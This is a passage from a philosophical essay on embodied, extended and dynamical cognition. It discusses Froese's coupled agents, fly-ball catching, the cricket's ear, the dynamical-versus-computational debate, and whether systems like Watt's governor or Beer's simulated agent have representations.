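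In isolation, the agent's neuron quickly came to rest, as the theorem requires. In the pair it kept oscillating and never quite repeated itself. Froese and colleagues ran the agents for 3,000 units of time and estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states move apart. A positive value is the usual sign of chaos. The exponent was 0.091 for the neuron in the pair and −0.414 for the neuron alone. The activity of the neuron in the pair also looked like that of a system with three variables.

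Recordings from a single neuron can be chaotic because they reflect the dynamics of the system that drives it. Each of the two agents has a two-dimensional position, a direction and one neuron, so the pair has eight variables, which is more than enough for chaos.

Beer had earlier made a two-neuron network chaotic by feeding it a rhythmic signal. Froese and colleagues don't count that signal as part of the network, because the network had no effect on it. They use the enactive criterion of operational closure, which the sound in their own model meets because what an agent hears depends on where it has moved. They conclude that the neuron's extra complexity is partly *constituted* by its coupling with body, world and partner.

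A model in which brain, body and world are coupled doesn't settle whether cognition extends across all three, as a thermostat shows. A metal strip held at a steady temperature settles at a fixed length, and a room with its heater stuck on settles at a fixed temperature. If the strip controls the heater through a switch that turns off at a slightly higher temperature than it turns on, both the strip's length and the room's temperature cycle up and down indefinitely. Neither would do so alone, and the switch makes the coupling between them highly nonlinear. Yet the expansion of the metal still takes place only in the strip, while the regulation of temperature takes place across the strip and the room. The model doesn't determine whether cognition is more like the expansion or the regulation.

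A thought experiment sharpens the same difficulty. Suppose we record the sound that reaches one agent's sensors during a run, then play it to the same neuron, started in the same state but with no body or partner. Because the equation depends only on the neuron's state and its input, the neuron will repeat exactly the same chaotic activity. So the activity requires the input, but not a feedback loop through a body and a partner. Froese and colleagues could answer that this neuron is merely driven from outside, like the one in Beer's experiment. But then the difference between the two cases lies in the organisation of the whole system, and they had set out to show something about the activity of the neuron itself.

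The chaos may not help the agents either. When Froese and colleagues let the discs pass through each other, the agents came to rest with their centres in exactly the same place, and the activity of both neurons settled. The algorithm rewarded closeness, and the agents were then as close as possible. The extended property therefore seems to be a by-product of the collisions rather than part of how the agents find each other.

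The model is good evidence for the explanatory claim, since nobody could predict the neuron's activity by studying it alone. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search systematically for other solutions, that they don't expect every coupled pair of such simple systems to behave this way, and that some activity in real brains comes mainly from the brain itself.

They also give a reply that doesn't need a model. One paragraph on a page can be to the right of another, but the relation "to the right of" has no location. If cognition is a relation between an agent and its world, it makes no sense to ask where cognition is. They admit that this argument persuades only people who already think cognition is such a relation.

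### What outfielders do when the ball misbehaves

The outfielder is a better test of what real people do. If fielders predict where the ball will land, we might expect them to look at it briefly, run straight to the spot at full speed and wait. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball* attributes this view to Chodosh and colleagues, who had the great fielder Willie Mays in mind. A fielder who follows Chapman's rule has to keep watching the ball, adjusts speed throughout, often runs a curved path, and arrives at about the same time as the ball.

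Both methods can produce catches and curved paths, so Fink, Foo and Warren changed the vertical motion of virtual balls in mid-flight. A fielder relying on an early prediction should at first keep going towards the old landing place, whereas one following Chapman's rule should change speed as soon as the ball's image speeds up or slows down. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), some of the flights were physically impossible, and the researchers tracked each player's head and glove. The players ran forwards or backwards as the rule requires. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite similar results for real pop-ups, which are hit almost straight up and can follow paths very far from a parabola.

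This was good evidence against a single prediction made at the start. It doesn't rule out a prediction that the runner keeps revising, which Aguado and López-Moliner later found support for when they altered gravity. In the second part of their experiment, the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and people pressed a button when they thought it had come back down to eye level. They pressed too early for balls that were larger than normal, as they would if they took the balls to be of normal size and therefore closer. None of the running rules predicts this. They also relied more on Earth's normal gravity, which had a weight of about a half in the timing judgement and about a fifth in the running. People seem to have relied on what they already knew once the ball was out of sight.

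Chapman's rule also covers how a fielder should run but not whether to try for the ball. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people don't use optical acceleration to judge whether they can reach a ball.

So fielders appear to combine continuous visual control with some prediction. This affects how much of the task we attribute to the brain, but it doesn't settle where cognition takes place. A runner who keeps revising a prediction is coupled to the ball as closely as one who follows the rule, and someone who thinks cognition takes place only in the brain can accept either method.

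### Changing the part and changing the whole

Wilson and Golonka think that experiments can identify what belongs to a cognitive system. They recommend working out what a task requires, listing the resources in brain, body and world that could meet those requirements, and then disturbing each resource to see whether performance changes as its supposed role predicts. Fink and colleagues disturbed the ball in this way. But disturbing an outside cause also changes its effects, as when turning down an oven spoils a scone, so a predicted change in performance doesn't show that the resource is part of the cognitive system.

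The philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed a stricter test in 2007, called *mutual manipulability*. A component is part of the mechanism for an activity if changing either one changes the other. For example, a rat with a damaged hippocampus gets lost in a maze, and when a healthy rat runs the maze, cells in its hippocampus become active. Applying the test also takes some common sense, because a rat's heart passes it too. Craver excludes the heart as a background condition, since stopping it disrupts nearly everything the rat does and not navigation in particular.

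The baseball fails the test because changing its flight changes the fielder's run, but stopping the run doesn't change the flight. Influence does run both ways between the fielder's running and the ball's angle of elevation, which depends on where the fielder is. Similarly, Beer's agent changes the falling object's position relative to itself but doesn't affect the fall. Otto's notebook passes the test because changing the entry to 51st Street makes him walk to 51st Street, and when he tries to remember something, he opens the notebook or writes in it.

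Crickets are a more interesting case because the candidate part is in the body. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards a male's song. She has an eardrum on each front leg, and an air-filled tube connects them, so sound reaches each eardrum both from outside and through the tube. The two waves arrive out of step by an amount that depends on the song's direction, and the eardrum nearer the male vibrates more strongly. A few nerve cells then turn her towards that side. These cells recover at a rate that suits the rhythm of her own species' song, so other songs excite them less. The roboticist Barbara Webb built robots along these lines, and they zigzagged towards the sound much as crickets do. Webb concluded that finding a mate this way "depends far more on the physical structure of the auditory apparatus" than on processing inside.

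de Wit (2024), in *Separating minimal from radical embodied cognitive neuroscience*, uses the cricket to distinguish two kinds of research that go by the same name. *Minimal* embodied neuroscience began with the finding that brain areas for movement and sensation are active when people do cognitive tasks. Its proponents conclude that the body matters to cognition through the way the brain represents it. *Radical* embodied neuroscience starts from the hypothesis that some constituents of cognition are outside the nervous system. De Wit puts Beer's models in the radical group, and thinks the minimal kind can't do much to change our understanding of the brain because it still looks for all of cognition there.

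Minimal embodiment is a version of the brain-bound view, so evidence for it does not count against that view. Researchers could show that motor cortex is essential for understanding the word "kick" without showing that legs play any part in understanding it.

De Wit argues that since no neural process by itself identifies the mate, the identification is not confined to the brain. Adams and Aizawa would object that this infers what the cognitive process consists of from what we need to explain the behaviour. But the tube has a stronger claim to be part of the process than a mere background cause does. Blocking it makes the female lose her sense of direction, and the vibrations in it change as she turns to follow a song. The male's song fails the test if he sings the same way whether or not she is coming. In that case, the test counts part of the cricket's body as part of the process but not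 the song. The argument from autonomy also made a stronger case for the body than for the world.

The cricket's ear might also count as part of cognition if the test is underived content. On Dretske's theory, the difference between the two eardrums could mean that the male is to the left, if its function is to indicate this. Natural selection would have given it that function without any convention. Adams and Aizawa count sensing as a clear example of cognition, and neither of their two conditions mentions the skull. Their arguments are mostly about notebooks and pencils, so they could accept the cricket's ear without changing their position much.

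Mutual manipulability also has limits. An experimenter starts the cricket tracking by playing it a song, and the song moves the eardrums directly. The change in the supposed part may therefore be an effect of the sound and not of changing the whole. Another limit is that experimenters have to specify the whole before they can apply the test. The tube is a part if the whole is finding a mate, but it supplies an input if the whole is the neural activity that steers the legs. Someone who holds that cognition takes place in the brain will choose the second description, and the test can't show that this choice is wrong.

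### Too mixed a collection for one science

Adams and Aizawa also argue, more practically, that even if cognition is defined to include tools, this definition is unlikely to lead to a science. Human memory shows regularities. For example, people remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, and can hold more if they group items into chunks. Adams and Aizawa see almost no chance of finding laws that cover both people and everything they use to help them remember, such as photograph albums, address books, computer databases and string tied round a finger.

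Clark replied that only empirical research can show whether processes in brains and tools follow common laws. Mathematicians have found similar statistical laws in the sizes of cities, the frequencies of words and the avalanches in piles of sand, which seemed just as unlikely to share any. Clark added that the brain's own processes may be of different kinds, since the vision that guides our hands may work differently from the vision that gives us experiences. Adams and Aizawa accept that the brain may contain many kinds of process, but they expect a limited number, because genes and development limit what neurons can do, whereas the range of possible tools has no such limit.

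At least one regularity holds between people as well as within one person. If someone wags both index fingers in opposite directions, faster and faster, the fingers suddenly start moving together. Froese and colleagues cite experiments in which two people swinging their limbs also fall into step as they speed up, although they are connected only by seeing each other. The dynamics of coordination seem to be much the same whether the link is within one nervous system or is visual contact between two people. This weakens the claim that we shouldn't expect such laws. But pendulum clocks on a shared wall also synchronise, and Adams and Aizawa had already noted that physicists apply a single concept of an oscillator to pendulums, molecules and pairs of stars. So although the law is real, it may not be a law about cognition.

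The objection has outlasted the debate over Otto. *From Complexity to Clarity* (*Adaptive Behavior*, May 2026) calls it the "motley crew argument" and addresses it as a core challenge to research on embodied, embedded, enactive and extended cognition. In this version, the research is less scientifically credible because of the range of factors that researchers count as constituents of a cognitive phenomenon.

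The objection that a single phenomenon has very mixed parts is different from the one about address books and string, and easier to answer. Adams and Aizawa themselves mention that rabbits digest some of their food twice, with bacteria continuing the digestion in the droppings before the rabbit eats them. A full account of this involves acids, microbes and the rabbit's behaviour. Physiologists could give one because they already agreed on what counts as digestion, whereas people who study catching, remembering and finding a mate have no such agreement about cognition.

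## Whether dynamical and computational accounts are rivals

Cognitive scientists have no agreed definition of computation either, so it is hard to say whether van Gelder's hypothesis competes with the computational one. McGregor, Virgo and Dyke (2007), in *A Critical Reappraisal of the Dynamical Approach to Cognition*, described the field's division into dynamical and computational camps as social. They questioned whether the dynamical school has any logical unity, proposed a taxonomy that divides it into finer components, and set out to clear up confusions about how dynamical systems relate to computation.

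Someone might doubt that the dynamical approach is a single position. Dynamicists have variously held that dynamical mathematics is the right tool for studying cognition, that cognitive agents are quantitative systems in van Gelder's sense, that they have no representations, and that the cognitive system includes the body and the world. In *The third contender* (1996), a critical examination of the approach, Eliasmith also attributes to them the claim that cognitive models should be low-dimensional, meaning that they should need only a few variables. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject most of the others. Schöner accepts the mathematics but keeps representations and locates cognition in the nervous system. Large neural networks are dynamical systems, but they have thousands of variables. Brooks's robots had no internal map, but Ronald Chrisley pointed out in a 1998 commentary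 on van Gelder that their control systems were digital in the same way as ordinary programs. The success of such robots is evidence that some behaviour needs no internal map, but not that dynamics should replace computation.

The history also suggests that the camps formed partly through allegiance. In the 1940s Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, a machine that kept its activity stable by changing its internal organisation when something disturbed it. Rorot (2022), in *Counting with Cilia*, notes that Ashby called it an "analogue computer". Yet later theorists drew lessons from it that led towards the enactive approach, whose supporters reject computational explanations of cognition.

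### A counter described as a dynamical system

Beer acknowledged in 2003 that Turing machines are dynamical systems in the broad sense, since they change state by a rule. A much smaller machine shows how this works. It has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and at each tick of a clock it registers whether a lamp is on:

$$q_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(q_t+1,\ 4) & \text{if the lamp is on}\\ 4 & \text{if the lamp is off and } q_t = 4\\ 0 & \text{if the lamp is off and } q_t < 4 \end{cases}$$

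This system meets all four of van Gelder's requirements for a digital computer. Its states are discrete, it changes in separate time steps, a finite set of rules determines each change, and its states can sensibly be interpreted as a count of how long the lamp has been on.

A dynamicist can describe the machine equally well. While the lamp is off, the machine has two resting states, 0 and 4, and the states in between lead to 0. While the lamp is on, 4 is the only resting state and all other states lead to it. Turning on the lamp removes the resting state at 0, just as a strong input removed one of the model neuron's resting states. If the lamp stays on for three ticks, the machine goes back to 0 afterwards, but if it stays on for four, the machine remains at 4 permanently. Similarly, the neuron switched permanently only if its input lasted longer than about 3.6 time units.

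So anyone who wants to call a system "dynamical, not computational" needs a narrower definition. Van Gelder proposed that a dynamical system's behaviour must depend systematically on distances between its states. The counter meets this definition, because it needs three ticks to get from 1 to 4 and only one to get from 3 to 4. These distances can be found by subtraction, without running the machine, so the counter also meets the requirement that van Gelder added in reply to Chater and Hahn.

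Van Gelder had allowed that a system can be both dynamical and digital. He compared this to an orange being both a Valencia and expensive, which are quite different properties. He expected such cases to be coincidental, contrived or trivial. The counter is trivial, but programs that count, keep time or add up evidence are among the most common.

Beer thought van Gelder was wrong to look for a mathematical boundary. In a 1998 commentary he observed that one can define distances on the integers, that cellular automata are dynamical systems with discrete states, and that van Gelder's definitions leave out analog computers. He also asked how anyone could tell whether a system jumps erratically around its state space because it is chaotic or because it follows a formal rule.

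A standard example from mathematics shows how serious that question is. The rule is to double a number between 0 and 1 and drop any whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, repeating this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. The distance between two nearby numbers doubles at every step, so two that start a thousandth apart are about a quarter apart after eight steps, which is how a chaotic system behaves. If the number is written in binary, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part removes the digit that has crossed the point. The rule can then be described as "delete the first symbol", without referring to size, and both descriptions are exactly right.

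Beer concluded that computational and dynamical mathematics are both so broad that no evidence could show an agent to be one kind of system and not the other. In his view, the real disagreement is over whether we gain more insight by following the information an agent extracts and stores, or by following how its own tendencies combine with those of its body and environment.

That conclusion may go too far. Van Gelder's definition was about causes as well as mathematics, because it required a digital computer's states to change as they do *because* of their digital properties. An experimenter can test this by nudging the system. A small voltage change in a functioning memory chip doesn't affect what the chip does next. Nudging the model neuron from 2.9 to 3.1 sends it to a different attractor, although nudging it from 0.42 to 0.5 makes no lasting difference. Memory chips also have an unstable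 region between their two stable voltages, but engineers design them to cross it quickly and give them time to settle. Beer's circle catcher spends each trial moving toward attractors that it never quite reaches. This is a factual difference between the circle catcher and a memory chip, though it is one of degree.

### What counts as computation

Other critics thought van Gelder had misdescribed the computational side. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, argued that van Gelder's division between computational and noncomputational approaches was artificial. Newell and Simon had claimed that intelligent systems are physical *symbol* systems, one special kind of computer. Van Gelder called this claim the computational hypothesis, and so classed connectionists, who model cognition with neural networks, as opponents of computation. Connectionists don't see themselves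 that way. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, for example, called their 1992 book *The Computational Brain*. Even Busemeyer and Townsend, whose work on decisions van Gelder presented as exemplary of the dynamical approach, wrote that their "computations are assumed to be realized by an underlying neural system".

Eliasmith also denied that Watt's governor could do for dynamicists what the Turing machine had done for computationalists. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, and mathematicians have proved it equivalent to other members of its class. The governor is a machine that can only serve as an analogy, and nobody can prove that a brain is or isn't relevantly similar to it.

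Eliasmith is right about how people use the word "computation", and by 1998 van Gelder had accepted that dynamical systems can compute. But a definition can also be too broad, as when Churchland and Sejnowski define a computer as a physical device whose states cause transitions to other states. This covers Watt's governor, and we learn very little about the brain by learning that it is a computer in this sense. The criticism about the governor applies to van Gelder's 1995 argument. In 1998 he relied instead on his definition of quantitative systems, which has a different weakness, shown by the counter.

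Rorot favours a definition between these extremes, on which a mechanism computes if its function is to process information according to rules, whether or not it contains representations. On this view all sensing is computation. Rorot's example is the cricket's ear, which filters sound, and de Wit used the same ear to argue for radical embodied neuroscience. The two uses are compatible, because Rorot's concerns what kind of process lets the cricket find a mate and de Wit's concerns where that process happens.

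Another way to reconcile the two accounts is to assign them to different levels. Alan Bundy, in another of the 1998 commentaries, borrowed the idea of a *virtual machine*, a computer that exists only as a program running on some other machine. He expected dynamical systems to provide the lower levels of cognition, and a symbolic machine running on top of them to do the reasoning. His example was van Gelder's work on his own article, which involved refining definitions, marshalling arguments and choosing words. Bundy asked what the quantitative variables would be in a dynamical account of that work, and what differential equations they would obey.

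Van Gelder had an answer to part of this, since he held that dynamical models apply at every level and can contain structured internal states without copying digital symbols. But he did not have a dynamical model of writing an article. Bundy's proposal doesn't fully remove the conflict, because van Gelder's nature hypothesis is about the highest level relevant to explaining a cognitive performance, and Bundy thinks that level is symbolic for reasoning.

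Bundy added that the symbolic machine might "leak". If someone stores the properties of several objects in a neural network and then tries to retrieve one object, the network may return a typical object that was never stored. People's memories might go wrong in similar ways. If so, a theory that mentioned only the symbols would miss some of the errors, but without the symbols it would be hard to explain why they are errors.

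### The argument from time

Van Gelder and Port argued more directly against symbolic models, on the grounds that "cognitive processes always unfold in real time". A symbolic model lists steps in order, whereas a differential equation gives the rate of change at every instant. Dynamicists conclude that symbolic models are incomplete. Weiskopf (2004), in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, finds two readings of the argument and rejects both.

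On one reading of the dynamical view, a cognitive system is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant. Van Gelder and Port thought that this follows from the fact that cognitive processes are physical. Weiskopf replies that even if every mental state is a physical state, not every physical change need be a mental change. Neurotransmitters can drift a little and muscle fibres contract imperceptibly while a person goes on thinking exactly the same thing. A dynamicist could say that cognition depends on some higher-level variable that also changes continuously, but that assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

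Van Gelder and Port gave tennis as an example of a task that needs a continuum of states, because the player must respond to surroundings that vary continuously. Weiskopf answers that players only need to tell positions and speeds apart well enough, and that discarding detail is as important to cognition as collecting it. Nerve cells send all-or-nothing spikes down their long fibres, probably because finely graded signals would get lost on the way.

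The intervals between spikes can vary continuously, as Bruce Bridgeman observed in his commentary on van Gelder, and this weakens the point about spikes. But it shows only that the nervous system could use a continuum of states. Whether small differences between those states matter has to be settled case by case. They matter in Beer's agent, where the network's state when a circle enters the still region helps determine whether the agent catches it.

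The other, more modest reading is that timing matters to how a cognitive system performs. The rules for the counter and for a Turing machine fix the order of states but not how long each step takes. Weiskopf agrees that an animal's survival depends on timing, but denies that a theory of its cognition must therefore include timing. His reason is *multiple realizability*, the idea that the same mental process can occur in different materials. Dividing 256 by 16 is the same process in neurons and in silicon, though it takes a different amount of time in each, so he attributes the duration to the hardware.

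Psychologists can make a symbolic model predict durations by assigning a time to each basic step. Dynamicists object that anyone can choose these times to fit the data. Weiskopf answers that psychologists can test the times on other tasks that use the same steps, and that neurons also limit what the times can be. Newell called one such limit the real-time constraint. For example, if a basic operation takes a hundredth of a second and a person responds within a second, the response can't involve more than a hundred operations in sequence.

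Weiskopf also points out that decision field theory has the same gap. In the simplified gamble described earlier, raising the threshold from 10 to 20 increases the average number of thoughts from about five to about fifteen, so the decision should take about three times as long, but this doesn't tell us how many seconds it will take. To predict seconds, Busemeyer and Townsend added a number, h, for how long each comparison takes, and fitted it to the data. A symbolic model can predict seconds in the same way, with a fitted time for each step.

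A dynamicist can reply that how Beer's agent sorts objects depends on the ratio between the speed of its neurons and the speed of its world. If the neurons, the agent's movements and the falling objects were all ten times slower, the agent would follow the same paths and catch the same objects, only over a longer time. Absolute speed therefore doesn't matter, as Weiskopf would expect. But changing the speed of the neurons alone does matter, and Beer found that the agent did much worse when its interneurons responded faster. A theory that left all timing to the hardware could not be used to predict which objects this agent would catch.

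This reply is compatible with multiple realizability, which Weiskopf suspects dynamicists of denying, because an agent made of other materials would behave the same way if the ratios were the same. It doesn't rule out symbolic models either, since a digital controller with the right timing could also do the job, as electronic governors do. The example shows that some cognitive theories have to include relative timing, but leaves open whether they also need differential equations.

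McGregor and colleagues used the idea of "cognition as it could be" to analyse what dynamicists say about time. The phrase echoes Christopher Langton's description of artificial life as the study of "life as it could be", and it suggests asking which features any possible thinker would need, not just which ones humans and other animals happen to have. Beer's agent, for example, still sorted objects even though the digital computer simulating it advanced its equations in small, separate steps. A creature whose states really did change in steps, in a world that did the same, could presumably sort objects too if the steps were short compared with the time an object took to fall. So for this kind of task, a possible mind seems to need a suitable ratio between its own speed and the world's, but not continuous time.

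Weiskopf also worries about generality. Esther Thelen and Linda Smith recommended studying individual infants in great detail, and Weiskopf thinks that equations fitted to one child's movements would be "little better than mathematical biography". Psychologists also want to know what people have in common, and they will often give up some precision to find out. The warning is sensible for that style of research, but it doesn't count against dynamical models in general. The same equation describes how finger movements synchronize in many different people, and decision field theory is meant to apply to anyone making a choice.

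### One agent analysed twice

In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams applied both kinds of analysis to a single simulated agent that had to judge the size of a falling object relative to one that had fallen before. This task is harder than telling circles from diamonds, because the right response to an object depends on something that is no longer there.

They first used information theory, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They used it to trace how information relevant to the task moves through the system until the agent combines it into a decision. They then analysed the same agent as a dynamical system to find the geometry and timing that produce the decision. As in the 2003 study, this involved freezing a changing quantity to see where the system would settle. Finally, they proposed a framework for relating the two analyses.

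The single model neuron shows how such analyses fit together. Suppose it starts at 0.42 and receives an input of 1 for two, three, four or five time units, all equally likely. Specifying which duration occurred takes two bits. When the input stops, the neuron's state is about 1.8, 2.5, 3.4 or 4.8, so reading the state at that moment gives both bits. Twenty time units later, the state is either 0.42 or 5.58 to two decimal places. Reading it then gives only one bit, which indicates whether the input lasted longer than about 3.6 units.

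Information theory measures how much the neuron retains, but it doesn't explain why the surviving bit separates inputs shorter than about 3.6 units from longer ones, rather than dividing them at some other length. The dynamics explain this, because an input of that length is just long enough to bring the state to the watershed at 3. But the neuron's equation doesn't specify which inputs it is likely to receive, and the amount of information depends on that. If every input lasted at least four units, the neuron would always end up at 5.58, and its state would carry no information about the input's length.

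Rorot takes Beer and Williams's work to show that the mathematical languages of dynamical systems theory and information theory are consistent and complementary, and this seems right. But it doesn't follow that the dynamical and computational hypotheses are compatible. In information theory, a state carries information about something if the two are correlated, as tree rings are with a tree's age. Van Gelder requires much more than that of a digital computer, so a model neuron can carry measurable information without being one. Someone could accept everything Beer and Williams did and either believe or deny that human reasoning is digital computation.

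In the talk abstract *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer treats information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical lenses for examining any system. He recommends asking what sorts of explanation each provides and how they are related, instead of which is "right". Mitchell goes further in *A Complex-Systems Perspective on the “Computation vs. Dynamics” Debate in Cognitive Science*, arguing that a full explanation of cognition will need both computational and dynamical notions.

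### No single dynamical hypothesis

If we can describe any system as a dynamical system, then finding that we can describe cognition that way is not much of a discovery. Beer (2023) makes this point in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*. He considers the mathematical idea of a dynamical system too weak on its own to be a scientific theory of anything. He also thinks that dynamical approaches to cognition are too rich and varied to fall under a single "dynamical hypothesis". McGregor and colleagues suspected something similar in 2007.

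According to *A Methodological Framework to Study Change in Team Cognition*, the dynamical hypothesis covers teams of people, whose collective states change over time and adapt to their surroundings. Van Gelder had restricted it to natural agents such as people and other animals. Teams may well be worth studying this way, but modelling them successfully would provide little evidence about whether an individual's reasoning is digital.

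Some dynamicists think that Beer is giving up too much. *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use* objects that his doubts could encourage instrumentalism, the view that dynamical models are useful tools and not claims about what minds really are. It proposes instead a metaphysics in which processes are the basic constituents of reality and stable things are what need explaining, so that life and cognition require fundamentally dynamic models. However, if everything consists of processes, so do the circuits of a desktop computer. Even if the metaphysics is true, then, it can't explain how minds differ from the digital machines that van Gelder contrasted them with.

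Chater and Hahn made a similar point in 1998. They compared the dynamical hypothesis with a "discrete hypothesis" about the mind that someone might have proposed before Turing and others developed the theory of symbolic computation. Such a hypothesis would have had almost no content, because it would not have said how the discrete states work. Beer agrees that the dynamical hypothesis needs more detail, and he sketches a more specific framework for cognitive science that draws on other ideas as well as dynamical ones. Similarly, astronomers can't predict where a planet will be just from the claim that planets obey differential equations. They need a specific law, such as Newton's law that the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance.

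## Whether dynamical agents have representations

Someone in London can plan a walk through Paris, remember that one bridge is closed, and choose another, all while Paris has no effect on her. If states of her brain stand for the streets, it is easy to see how all the planning can go on in her head. This is probably the most intuitive reason for holding the brain-bound view. According to Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), a system that has representations can operate on them and ignore the world, so dynamicists who want to join mind and world have a motive to eliminate representations. If they succeed, defenders of the brain-bound view lose this argument but keep the evidence from brain damage and brain stimulation.

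### The arm angle and the valve

Van Gelder's example of a system without representations was Watt's governor, whose arms swing out and close the steam valve as the engine speeds up. Bechtel, a philosopher of science, replied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed.

On Bechtel's account, a representation involves the thing represented, the representation itself and a user. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that fire faster when a small blob moves across their part of the visual field, whether or not the blob is a bug. Bechtel thinks we can still call the cells bug detectors, because the frog responds to their firing in a way that catches bugs. On his view, how the user responds to a signal determines what it represents. The philosopher Ruth Millikan goes further, holding that a representation need never have matched anything. The radiation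 alarm at a power station that never leaks can give only false alarms, but these still represent leaks.

The governor also has three parts, and each works by different physics. Steam pressure and load determine the speed of the flywheel, rotation lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The speed of a wheel can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something that can.

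Van Gelder had offered four reasons for denying that the angle represents the speed, and Bechtel answers each of them:

- Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel says that they describe one without using the word, since they explain that the arms rise with the speed and so close the valve.
- A correlation isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and adds that the valve uses the angle.
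- The arms lag behind the speed, so the two don't even correlate properly. Bechtel treats the lag as misrepresentation, which any account of representation has to allow.
- The angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why something can't stand for a thing that it also changes.

The last answer is convincing. A driver who glances at the speedometer and slows down changes the speed because of the reading, but it was still a reading of the speed.

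It is harder to show that the valve uses the angle *because* the angle stands for the speed. If someone lifts the arms by hand, the valve closes however slowly the engine is running, so the angle certainly controls the valve. But a gear between a crank and a wheel also passes motion along, and nobody thinks the gear represents the crank. Bechtel relies on the arms' purpose, which is to register speed. Watt gave them that purpose, whereas natural selection supplies it in the frog's case, so even if the arm angle has content, it may be the kind that Adams and Aizawa call derived.

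In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, Chemero (2000) separates two claims in the dynamicists' position. The *ontological* claim is that cognitive systems contain no representations, and the *epistemological* claim is that we can explain these systems without mentioning any. Chemero defines representation by its function, much as Bechtel does, and concludes that the ontological claim is probably false while the epistemological one may be true. For the governor, we can calculate everything the arms and the engine will do from their two equations, and adding that the angle represents the speed doesn't seem to give us another prediction.

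A governor that "hunts" shows what Chemero's challenge amounts to. Suppose again that the engine has no tendency of its own to settle, and that the friction in the hinges is just at the limit of stability, so the speed swings up and down for ever. The speed falls fastest when the arms are highest, because the valve is then most nearly closed. In a steady swing, the speed also falls fastest as it passes through its normal value. So the arms are highest when the speed is normal, and at their normal angle when the speed is highest or lowest. Over a whole cycle, the correlation between angle and speed is zero.

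Bechtel can still say that the arms have the function of registering speed, with Millikan's alarm as a precedent. An engineer needs the equations to find out why the engine is hunting and how much friction would stop the hunting, but she can tell from the arms' function what sort of device could replace them if they broke.

### Three tests

The psychologist François Tonneau thinks van Gelder and Bechtel reach different conclusions because they are using different conceptions of representation. It helps to separate three tests that people apply when they ask whether an inner state represents something:

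1. **Correlation.** The state varies with the thing.
2. **Use.** Some part of the system uses the state because it stands for the thing.
3. **Absence.** The system can use the state in this way when the thing is not there to affect it.

Tree rings pass only the test of correlation. The arm angle of Watt's governor passes that test when the engine runs steadily but fails it when the engine's speed oscillates. The arm angle passes the test of use if Watt's purpose in designing the governor counts.

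The governor's arms fail the test of absence because they can register a speed only while that speed is turning them. If the belt that drives the spindle breaks, the arms drop, the valve opens fully and the engine races. So in one clear sense van Gelder is right that the governor has no representations, but in that sense many undoubted signals, such as the frog's bug detectors, may not be representations either.

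Both of the stricter tests for representation have some claim to the word. Van Gelder, following the philosopher John Haugeland, defines a representation as a state that stands in for some other state of affairs and so lets the system behave appropriately towards it. Bechtel takes "stands in for" to mean that the valve in the Watt governor responds to the angle of the arms in place of the engine's speed. Beer, discussing Haugeland and Clark, takes it to mean guiding behaviour in place of things that are absent, including things that don't exist.

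### Looking for a circle detector

Beer asked similar questions about his circle catcher, in which he had found no detector for circles, corners or width. The interneurons are active at several moments in a trial, whichever shape is falling. Beer thinks this activity matters because it affects the agent's movements and its sensitivity to later sensory input. He calls it "dynamics for a purpose" and doubts that the word "representation" adds anything.

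The agent may still represent something simpler than shape. Four of the interneurons respond more to objects on one side than on the other, so their activity correlates with where the object is. The motor neurons depend on this activity to move the agent, and the evolutionary algorithm kept the connections that made the movements successful. By Bechtel's standard, the activity looks like a representation of the object's side that the motor neurons use. Beer was looking for states that match the words we use for the task, such as "circle", "corner" and "decision", but an agent could represent an object's location without representing what the object is.

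Beer would resist this. He warns that if any internal state that correlates with something counts as a representation, nearly every system has representations and the computational theory of mind loses its empirical content. He also argues that when damage to one part produces a particular mistake, this shows only that the part has a role in the dynamics. These are good reasons not to rely on correlation alone, but they are weaker against the test of use. A stone warming in the sun fails that test, because its temperature correlates with the sunlight but the stone doesn't use it to do anything.

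Bullock (2003), in *Making Room for Representation*, a commentary on Beer's study, asks whether a dynamical analysis would find representations if they were there. A description of colliding atoms has no place for representations, even if the atoms make up a computer running a chess program. If dynamical analysis is like that, failing to find a representation is very weak evidence that there is none. Bullock adds that an agent's representations may stand for things that matter to its own workings but that we have no words for, so researchers could miss them by looking for representations of circles and corners.

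The clocked counter with five states illustrates the worry. We can describe it fully by its resting states and the way the lamp removes one of them, without mentioning counting, yet its designer could have built it to count. Dynamicists could check their method by analysing a system that everyone agrees has representations, in the way that Beer analysed his agent, and seeing whether the representations show up. Until they do this, it is safer to read Beer's result as a failure to find the particular things he looked for. Bullock also thinks that an account without representations should explain why the agent's behaviour looks meaningful to us, when the motion of a falling rock doesn't.

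### Mistakes

Many philosophers think that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent that thing. The agent in Beer's study makes mistakes, but Beer sees no need to call them misrepresentations. He compares catching a circle to juggling, in which a badly timed throw destroys the pattern even though the juggler holds no false belief about the balls. In the same way, when the agent mistakenly avoids a circle, its movements and the circle's are no longer coordinated.

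This seems right about the agent, because its classification of an object consists only in where it ends up. But people can judge correctly and still act wrongly. Clark imagines someone who reads a sign on a broken toilet saying not to flush it, understands the sign, and flushes anyway. Someone could also misread a sign and get the right result by luck. Clark argues that once judgement and behaviour can differ like this, misrepresentation is no longer the same thing as unsuccessful behaviour. He thinks the natural way to describe the flusher is to say that one of the processes competing to control her hand involved a representation of the goal of not flushing, and that this process lost.

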